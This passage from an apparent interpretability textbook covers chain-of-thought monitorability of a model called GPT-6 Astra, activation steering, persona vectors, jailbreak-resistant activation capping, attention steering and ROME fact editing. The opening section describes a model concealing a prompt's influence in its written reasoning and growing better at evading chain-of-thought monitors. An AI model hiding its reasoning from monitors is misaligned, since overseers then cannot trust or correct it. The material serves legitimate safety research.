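All of these methods need a chain of thought to examine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when it is prevented from reasoning in text. Some of these tasks required an immediate number as the answer, so the model couldn't have moved its reasoning into the answer or into calls to other software. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task the model can do this way may have grown about tenfold, measured by how long a person would need.

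Even when Astra is free to reason in text, it tends to write less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. To measure the effect, OpenAI had a second model read only the prompt and the chain of thought, then answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. This monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from short chains that left out the evidence the monitor needed, and the gap narrowed as chains got longer.

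It persisted in one set of health questions, where the prompt contained a patient's opinion that measurably shifted Astra's answers. In its written reasoning, Astra justified each answer as if it had reached it independently, even in long chains. However, Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers to these questions more often than Sol did.

Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models problems along with an instruction about the form or content of their reasoning, for example to avoid certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

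| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Nothing in that text could have helped, so the model must have retrieved the name internally. Both older models wrote down a candidate, William Clark, despite the instruction.

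Recalling a name takes few steps. For tasks that need written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the necessary steps inside unrelated text. *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. More tasks fall into that group as models learn to do more in a single pass, and the document calls for ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

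OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. This control grew during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to work without written steps. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that architectural changes aren't responsible.

The architecture could still affect the computation a model does without writing it down. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running some layers repeatedly before producing a token. In such a model, a result from a late layer could return to an earlier one without first becoming a token. The model could then run the same layers once for each step of a sum, as it does when it writes the steps down, but leave no text of those steps to read.

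## Steering by adding or removing directions in the residual stream

In steering, researchers add a vector to the residual stream while the model writes. The vector represents something general, such as a tendency to agree with the user, and is the same for every prompt, whereas patching inserts an activation from one particular prompt. Researchers can use steering to control a model, for example to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. They can also use it to test how the model represents a behaviour, although a vector can change behaviour without being what the model normally uses.

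### The recipe

Most steering vectors come from contrasting prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out a recipe that later work has largely kept:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the behaviour. Each pair here is one two-option question, followed in one copy by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and in the other by the letter of the opposite answer.
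2. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at the answer letter.
3. Subtract one activation from the other and average over all $n$ pairs.
4. Try the vector at every layer on new questions and keep the layer with the largest effect.
5. Add the vector, times a strength $\alpha$, at every position after the user's prompt. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the behaviour.

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

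The two copies differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction cancels the topic of the question. If "A" marks the answer that shows the behaviour in half the pairs and "B" marks it in the other half, the letters cancel too.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that steering vectors usually work best about halfway through a model. Panickssery and colleagues found that the best layer was 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model and usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then.

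### Why too much strength breaks the text

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. The first represents how favourable a judgement is, and the second represents that an adjective should come next. Two favourable reviews give the activations (2, 1) and (1, 3), with a mean of (1.5, 2). Two unfavourable ones give (−1, 3) and (0, 1), with a mean of (−0.5, 2). The steering vector is the favourable mean minus the unfavourable mean, (2, 0).

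For the prompt "The film was", the activation is (−0.5, 2). The unembedding vectors are (1, 2) for "good", (−1, 2) for "bad" and (2, 0) for "joy". Each word's logit is the dot product of its vector with the activation.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Activation | Logits for "good", "bad", "joy" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 2) | 3.5, 4.5, −1 | 27%, 73%, 0.3% |
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 5.5, 2.5, 3 | 88%, 4%, 7% |
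| 3 | (5.5, 2) | 9.5, −1.5, 11 | 18%, 0%, 82% |

At strength 1 the model changes its verdict, and at strength 3 it writes "The film was joy". Each unit of strength raises a token's logit by the dot product of its unembedding vector with $v$, which is 2 for "good" and 4 for "joy". At a high enough strength, the token with the largest dot product has the highest logit whether or not it fits the sentence.

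Normalisation adds to the damage. In the example, the number that encodes that an adjective should come next makes up 97% of the activation's length before steering and 34% at strength 3, so after rescaling, later layers receive a much weaker signal about grammar. In a real model, researchers usually add the vector at a middle layer, and its effect passes through many nonlinear steps, so the logits don't change linearly with steering strength.

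### Removing a direction or setting its level

To remove a direction instead of adding it, one subtracts whatever the activation contains along it. If $r$ is the direction with length 1, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (r\cdot h)\,r$$

Removing the direction turns (−0.5, 2) into (0, 2) in the example, making "good" and "bad" equally likely. This erases the unfavourable judgement without adding a favourable one. Ablation experiments use the same operation. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, only the purpose differs, since steering aims to change a behaviour and ablation aims to find its cause. Researchers have traced refusal in chat models largely to a single direction.

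Adding a fixed vector ignores how much of the behaviour is already there, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) emphasises. If one prompt gives a first entry of −0.5 and another gives 3, adding (2, 0) produces 1.5 and 5, so the same strength may be right for the first prompt and too much for the second. Replacing the component along $r$ with a chosen value $c$ avoids this:

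$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c - r\cdot h)\,r$$

### Other sources of vectors

A linear probe also provides a direction, but a direction that reads a concept well can be a poor choice for writing it. In the earlier example, a model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), while (1, −1) reads "cat" and (0, 1) reads "happy". Adding the reading direction (1, −1) raises the "cat" reading by 2 but also lowers the "happy" reading by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises only the "cat" reading. Differences of means are therefore better suited to changing a concept than probes, which are better suited to detecting it.

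Without labelled examples, one can steer with an SAE feature instead, either by adding its direction or by fixing its activation at a chosen value. J-lens vectors suit concepts that a single word can name, such as "spider" in the question about legs. One can also get a vector by editing a description from a natural language autoencoder. If the aim is only to control the model, one can train a vector directly to make the desired responses more likely.

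In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted vectors from prompts that give examples of a task, such as a list of words with their opposites. They first averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They kept the heads for which this most increased the probability of the right answer, 10 of 448 in GPT-J, and added up those heads' average outputs to get the function vector.

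They added it about a third of the way through each model, on prompts that contained a question and no examples:

| Model | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures average six tasks and count only questions that the model could answer after ten examples. In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave 9.5% accuracy, so most of the gain came from selecting the heads. The selected heads attended mainly to the example answers, the same positions where label words collect information. The vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger later computation rather than simply promoting the answer words.

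### Contrastive vectors on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested each of seven behaviours on 50 new questions. Corrigibility here means accepting changes by the developers, and myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward sooner. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, for the model with 13 billion parameters at steering strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The last two columns give results with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour.

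| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Neither | Vector added | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
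| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Adding the vector worked for every behaviour except sycophancy. It beat the system prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and using both beat either alone on five. The researchers tried several system prompts but acknowledge that better ones may exist.

The vectors came from one-letter answers, so an effect on free text is less expected. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's written answers out of 10. Adding the vector raised the score for corrigibility from 2.8 to 4.7 and for myopic reward from 1.7 to 4.4, but refusal stayed at 4.6.

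### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the recipe for character traits. Their pipeline needs only a description of the trait, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reuse it in *Steer Like the LLM*. A language model writes five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and a set of questions. The model under study answers every question ten times under each instruction, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several uses for the vector besides eliciting traits: subtracting it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced, monitoring a model by measuring how far its activations point along it, and applying it during training.

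Suppressing a trait seems easier than producing one. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that the original models showed the traits in 4–34% of cases and that steering against the traits reduced this to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40% at the highest strength. Each result comes from a single run.

The effect of steering grows fairly regularly with the strength of the added vector. *PERSONA* (2026) used vectors for both ends of five personality dimensions, such as introversion and extraversion. As the strength rose from −1 to 2, three judge models from different organisations rated the traits as steadily more pronounced. Traits that the model had learned in post-training had little room to increase.

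### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the character that a post-trained model plays by default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. These averages differed most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other, and the default assistant was close to the evaluator end. They defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over the roles that the model played fully.

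When told to act as an economist or a debugger, the models normally still described themselves as AI systems. Steering them away from the assistant end made them adopt the role completely. For example, Qwen, as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, poetic style whatever the role.

Steering in the other direction made the models harder to manipulate. Jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona succeeded in 65–89% of cases without steering. Moving the models towards the assistant end reduced this considerably, usually because they gave a harmless answer rather than because they refused. But adding a vector at every token also pushes activations that were already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore changed an activation only when its component along the axis $v$ was below a threshold $\tau$:

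$$h_{\text{new}} = h - v\,\min(v\cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $v$ of length 1 and $\tau = 3$, this method, which they call activation capping, raises a component of 1 along $v$ to 3 and leaves a component of 5 unchanged. They set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of the values recorded while the models played the assistant and the other roles, which is about the assistant's average.

Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The layers and threshold were chosen by comparing many settings on these same evaluations, so the reduction may be somewhat overstated.

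The axis comes partly from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models with it, the models' self-descriptions were more often of helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often mentioned a religious purpose.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

An instruction can do much of what steering does. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of SAE features and used each method to work the concepts into answers to ordinary requests. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. They chose the best steering strength for each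 concept on half of the requests and reported the score on the other half.

Each method was also tested on how well it detects a concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small addition to the weights, and ReFT-r1 trains one direction for detection and steering together.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
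| LoRA | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The probe detects concepts as well as any other method in the table but steers worst, as one would expect if the direction that detects a concept differs from the one that produces it. SAE features score low partly because of their labels, which were generated automatically. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature produces the wrong concept.

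*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabeled SAE features of Gemma 2 9B by matching when they were active to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts. With labels from several of the forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. But *Steering LLMs?* kept only the 50 best matches per forum and layer, while *AxBench* drew concepts at random, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well but not that a typical one does.

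Heyman and Vandeputte closed more of the gap by studying what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and subtracted. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Their method computes a separate strength for each token from its activation:

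$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,v$$

They trained $w$, $b$ and $v$ in all layers together to reproduce the changes that the instruction causes. The next table shows how strongly the answers expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), scored out of 100. To make the comparison fair, they set each method's strength so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

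| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 29 | 30 | 35 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant strength | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength set per token | 93 | 96 | 84 |
| Prompting | 92 | 96 | 72 |

Most of the improvement comes from training vectors in all layers, and only a little from varying the strength. On the *AxBench* concepts for layer 20, the per-token method scored 0.87 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.12 on the larger one, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. On the smaller model, the answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

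For instructions about format, prompting often still worked better than steering. In Gemma 2 9B, prompting worked 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the best steering method. A single vector can't express a number, as in "use three sections". Combining a vector with the written instruction raised the success rate to as much as 93%.

Fine-tuning has improved as well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.91 for LoRA on the smaller Gemma model, where Wu and colleagues had measured 0.64, and 0.87 for a trained shift of the activations. Much of the apparent difference between methods may therefore reflect how carefully each was tuned. The prompting baseline seems more stable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports 1.079 on the larger model, compared with the original 1.075.

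So steering can now match prompting on these tests, but the best steering methods learn from prompted answers. If an instruction already works, using it is simpler than steering. These comparisons also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, which follow instructions less reliably than current models.

### Side effects and interference

In the *AxBench* tests, increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant to the request for every method. Panickssery and colleagues describe the damage to general knowledge from their vectors as minimal. On questions with two options, the unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and most vectors changed this by 0.02 or less in one direction. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which a developer might well want to do, reduced it to 0.57. Guessing gives 0.5, so this removed almost half of the model's margin over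 guessing.

Knowledge benchmarks also miss changes in other behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* suggests that persona vectors partly overlap with refusal. In its tests, this overlap mostly made models safer, except with the sycophancy vector in Llama. It recommends running several safety benchmarks alongside capability tests.

Results also vary with the prompt's format. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's function vectors on 20 other prompt layouts. Without examples, accuracy averaged 40% and varied widely, compared with an average of 57.5% for the original layout. A bigger change in format can make the vector ineffective. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same task from open questions and from multiple-choice questions, and found them nearly at right angles to each other.

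They then steered Llama 3.1 70B towards opposites on a prompt that ended with "salty" and mixed two tasks, opposites and translation into French. The vectors had captured the format of the examples they came from as well as the task. A vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, one from French examples made the beginnings of French words such as "doux" more likely, and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

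Two steering vectors can also interfere with each other. If both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, adding 4 units of the second also adds 2 units along the first. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined traits in pairs and found that they weakened each other only when steering could readily change both. Traits that the models showed by default stayed stable. It also found that the usual method gave no working vector for some traits, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked.

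### What successful steering says about the model

If adding a vector makes a model sycophantic, later layers respond to that vector, but perhaps in a way that never occurs without steering. The direction may be dormant on ordinary text, as in the small network that Makelov and colleagues constructed, or the vector may only promote sycophantic words, as in the "joy" example above. Several controls help narrow down the possibilities.

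The easiest control is to add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If they have the same effect, the change in behaviour is a general response to disturbance. Random vectors are a weak control, however, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. Vectors extracted in the same way for unrelated concepts are a stricter control.

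Ablation tests whether the model itself uses a direction. If it does, removing that direction from unsteered activations should weaken the behaviour. Opiełka and colleagues found that steering and this kind of evidence can disagree. Besides function vectors, they built concept vectors from attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same task across English, French and multiple-choice prompts. Steering with concept vectors worked in all three formats, raising the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points. But when they patched heads one at a time to see which ones restored the right answer, they found almost entirely different heads, with no overlap between the top five of each kind in any of the four models.

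The concept vectors change the answer, but the heads they come from don't appear to be the main ones that normally produce it. Patching single heads can miss components that compensate for each other, so the concept heads may matter more than this test shows. The function vectors come from heads that do affect the answer, but the vectors don't represent the task independently of its format.

The third control is to compare the steered activations with natural ones. Heyman and Vandeputte did this by measuring how far the change from steering, $\Delta_{\text{steer}}$, was from the change that an instruction causes:

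$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}}\rVert}$$

The error measures how far the steered activations are from the prompted ones, scaled so that no steering gives an error of 1. When a vector was added in a single layer, the error in that layer was above 1, so steering made the activations less like the prompted ones. The error fell below 1 in later layers, possibly because those layers partly corrected the disturbance. With vectors trained in all layers, the error for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B was lower from layer 10 onwards than the difference between two instructions with the same meaning. Steering in all layers is therefore much better evidence about what the instruction does than steering in a single layer.

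The strength of an intervention matters for the same reason. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of nodes in an attribution graph that would keep Gemma 2 2B's output the same when the prompt was altered. On film reviews, fixing the five nodes with the highest attribution achieved this in only 41% of cases, so high attribution doesn't guarantee control. The sets found by the search averaged 1.5 nodes and achieved it in 92% of cases, but the search held each node at 6.5 times its highest recorded activity on variations of the prompt. A node that determines the output at that level may contribute little at its usual level.

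Activation capping comes closer to natural conditions, because it raises the component along the Assistant axis only to a value that the model often reaches without intervention. The component also predicts behaviour without steering. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. The axis does not fully explain harmful behaviour, because the model gave harmful answers more often as a "demon" than as an "angel", although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

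## Changing behaviour through attention, weights and training

A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later layer, including layers unrelated to the target behaviour. Researchers can also intervene more narrowly, for example on the output of a few attention heads or on the attention that one part of the prompt receives. They can also change the weights, so that the model produces different activations from then on.

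### Shifting the output of selected heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA 7B answer more truthfully. For each of its 1,024 attention heads, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA. The best head reached 83% accuracy, while many did no better than chance. They kept the 48 best heads, and for each one took the difference of means between true and false answers as a direction $\theta$. While the model writes, the intervention shifts each of these heads along its direction:

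$$\text{output}_i = W_O\Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta$. The chosen strength, $\alpha = 15$, puts the heads' activations far outside their usual range.

Because the shift is the same at every token, it adds up to one constant vector per layer, which can be stored in the model as a bias. The method is therefore closely related to adding a steering vector, except that the vector is limited to what the selected heads could output.

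On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well just by declining to comment. But the loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.56 to 2.92, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 30%. On Vicuna, a similar model, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but that probability halved and the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

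On the original LLaMA, with less data, the intervention scored 43.5%, a prompt with worked examples scored 49.5%, and the two together scored 51.4%. Shifting all the heads scored 35.4% at its best strength, compared with 42.3% for the selected heads under the same conditions. The directions also slightly improved results on three question sets other than TruthfulQA.

### Giving part of the prompt more attention

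One can make a model follow an instruction more closely by adding a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax. This multiplies those tokens' weights by $e^B$, and the softmax then rescales the weights of all tokens to sum to 1. If an instruction gets 10% of a head's attention and $e^B = 9$, its share rises to 50%, and the share of the rest of the prompt falls from 90% to 50%.

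*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of this idea. PASTA, from 2023, lowers the scores outside the instruction in heads that researchers must first select by testing. SpotLight acts on all heads, but only when the instruction gets less than a target share of the attention. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), which introduced SpotLight, reports better instruction following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Guardieiro and colleagues' own method, InstABoost, adds the same $B$ in every head and layer.

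They justify it with an idealised model in which each layer applies if-then rules that it finds in the prompt. If $m$ rules from the instruction and $k$ rules from the rest of the prompt apply, the boost multiplies the strength that competing text needs to override the instruction by

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, four others and $e^B = 9$, this is 2.6. The same calculation predicts that the boost also weakens harmless parts of the prompt, such as the details of the user's question, which is the main drawback. If $B$ is too large, the model follows the instruction but its response is no longer relevant to what the user asked. Guardieiro and colleagues report this loss of relevance for SpotLight. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, InstABoost matched or beat prompting, steering vectors and the other two methods on 15 tasks.

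### Editing keys and values instead

Changing attention weights is also slow. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so a method that edits the table can't use those implementations. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured 24.7 milliseconds per token on Llama 3.1 8B with attention steering and 10.3 without it.

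Their own method, V-Steer, multiplies the cached value vectors instead. Making $v_j$ nine times as long increases that position's contribution as much as making its weight nine times as large would. But nothing rescales the other positions. In the example above, the rest of the prompt would keep its full contribution. The edit happens once, before the model starts writing, and generation then takes 10.4 milliseconds per token. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) edits the keys of the highlighted tokens, which changes how much attention they attract:

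$$k' = k + g\,P k$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of the key that lies along directions learned in advance, and $g$ sets the strength.

Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on prompts in which the system message and the user give conflicting instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. The model is supposed to follow the developer's system message. For the first token of the answer, they calculated how much each attention head's output from each instruction contributes to the logit of the model's preferred token. They then edited only the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more, strengthening the system message and weakening the user's instruction.

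On one set of these prompts, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system message 4.9% of the time. Adding a sentence saying that the model must always follow the constraint raised this to 31.7%, and V-Steer raised it to 92.0%. Attention steering reached 58–79% across the settings tested and did worse than V-Steer in each. On a broader benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.6 with V-Steer and a prompt that explained the hierarchy, compared with 46.5 for a version fine-tuned to follow it.

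V-Steer requires the conflicting parts of the prompt to be identified. A cruder version treats the whole system message as one side and the whole user message as the other, which also weakens the user's question. At the default strength, this version lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%, a loss of about a fifth of the model's margin over guessing. A gentler setting kept accuracy at 64.2% and still raised obedience from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the two messages agreed, V-Steer had little effect on most scores but lowered two safety scores by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

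### Writing a fact into an MLP

Edits to activations or cached values last for one run. An edit to the weights is permanent, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey. The best-known method for changing a single fact is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with their causal tracing experiments. It treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a store that turns keys into values. A key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at one position, and the value $Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME does the following:

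1. It averages the neuron activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over several texts. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. It searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, write the third step as

$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

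The update is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

$C$ records which directions are common among keys in ordinary text, and using its inverse reduces the edit's effect along those directions. Take $k_* = (1, 1)$ and another key $(1, 0)$. If both directions are equally common, the output for $(1, 0)$ changes half as much as the output for $k_*$. If the first direction contributes four times as much to $C$ as the second, the output for $(1, 0)$ changes only a fifth as much.

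### Whether locating a fact helps to change it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, and the edits worked. Many readers took this as evidence that the facts were stored in those layers and that locating a fact shows where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the second claim. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J output correctly, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer and how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer.

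The strength of the tracing effect was a poor guide to where edits would work. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, its correlation with edit success was −0.13, and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages make the result look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from the last layer's failures, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points.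 Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, a task that closely resembles the tracing experiment.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Even if a fact is in layer 16, an edit in layer 6 can put a stronger signal for the new answer into the residual stream. On this view, tracing shows where information about a fact is during a run, whereas a successful edit shows where new information can be inserted and is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

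The choice of layer may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In single examples from GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues found that tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 for the location of the Eiffel Tower, depending on the phrasing.

Localization can sometimes guide control. Tracing helped identify the subject's last token as the position to edit. Interventions on activations also depend on location much more than weight edits do. For example, replacing an intermediate result in Claude Opus 4.5's three-step sum worked only at certain depths. Replacing an activation has an effect only after the model has computed it and before the model uses it, whereas a weight edit can supply new information at any earlier point.

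In the head-level methods, selecting heads mainly limited damage to the output. When V-Steer was applied to every head instead of only the selected ones, the model obeyed the system message slightly more often, but repetitive, broken text became 14 times as common, though still rare at 0.29%. With inference-time intervention, the selected heads could be shifted more strongly than the full set without damaging the output. Knowing where to intervene can therefore be worthwhile even when intervening elsewhere would also produce the behaviour.

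### Consequences of an edit, and many edits in a row

A model that has really learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also change its answers about which country the tower is in and which river is nearby. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested these ripple effects on about 5,000 edits and found that editing methods mostly failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

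Benz and colleagues give an example of how an edited fact can differ from a learned one. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" reached the top of the logit lens readout at layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. The edit seems to promote the answer word directly instead of changing a fact that later layers look up. If so, it may not help with questions that need Musk's birthplace only as an intermediate step, because the layers that would use the birthplace receive only a signal for the word. This suggests an explanation for the missing ripple effects, but one example read with one lens doesn't establish it.

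A single edit can also ruin the model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on unrelated text rose fiftyfold. Two other edits, about Sri Lanka and Germany, did not cause this damage. The difference fits earlier findings that the model collapses when the edited subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator in ROME's formula then deviates by orders of magnitude, which makes the update enormous. The first position often serves as an attention sink and has unusual activations, which probably contributes to the collapse.

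Repeated edits can damage a model even when each one looks harmless. Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that models edited many times with ROME or a related method gradually lost earlier edits and some general abilities, then suddenly collapsed. A corrected implementation of ROME removed much of the sudden collapse. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit restrict each update to directions in which the keys for existing knowledge have almost no component. This protects old facts, but it doesn't by itself make the model apply the consequences of a new one.

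### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and it can teach a model more than its developers intended. Examples that contain both flattery and useful medical knowledge may teach both. One response is to subtract a sycophancy vector whenever the finished model runs. Another, which Chen and colleagues call preventive steering in their work on persona vectors, is to add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

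Suppose the training examples have a sycophancy level of 3 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training raises the model's level to 3. If researchers add 3 units of the vector during training, the model's outputs already match the examples' level, so training doesn't change the weights to make the model more sycophantic. When the researchers remove the vector after training, the level is 0. If they instead subtracted 3 units during training, the weights would change to offset the subtraction, and the level would be 6 once they stopped subtracting.

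Chen and colleagues found that preventive steering limited the shift towards the unwanted trait and preserved general knowledge better than subtracting the vector from the finished model. Ideally, the finished model then runs without any intervention. But developers have to know in advance which trait to prevent, and must choose the steering strength well. If the vector overlaps with something the model should learn, preventive steering can suppress that too.

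### Counterfactual reflection training

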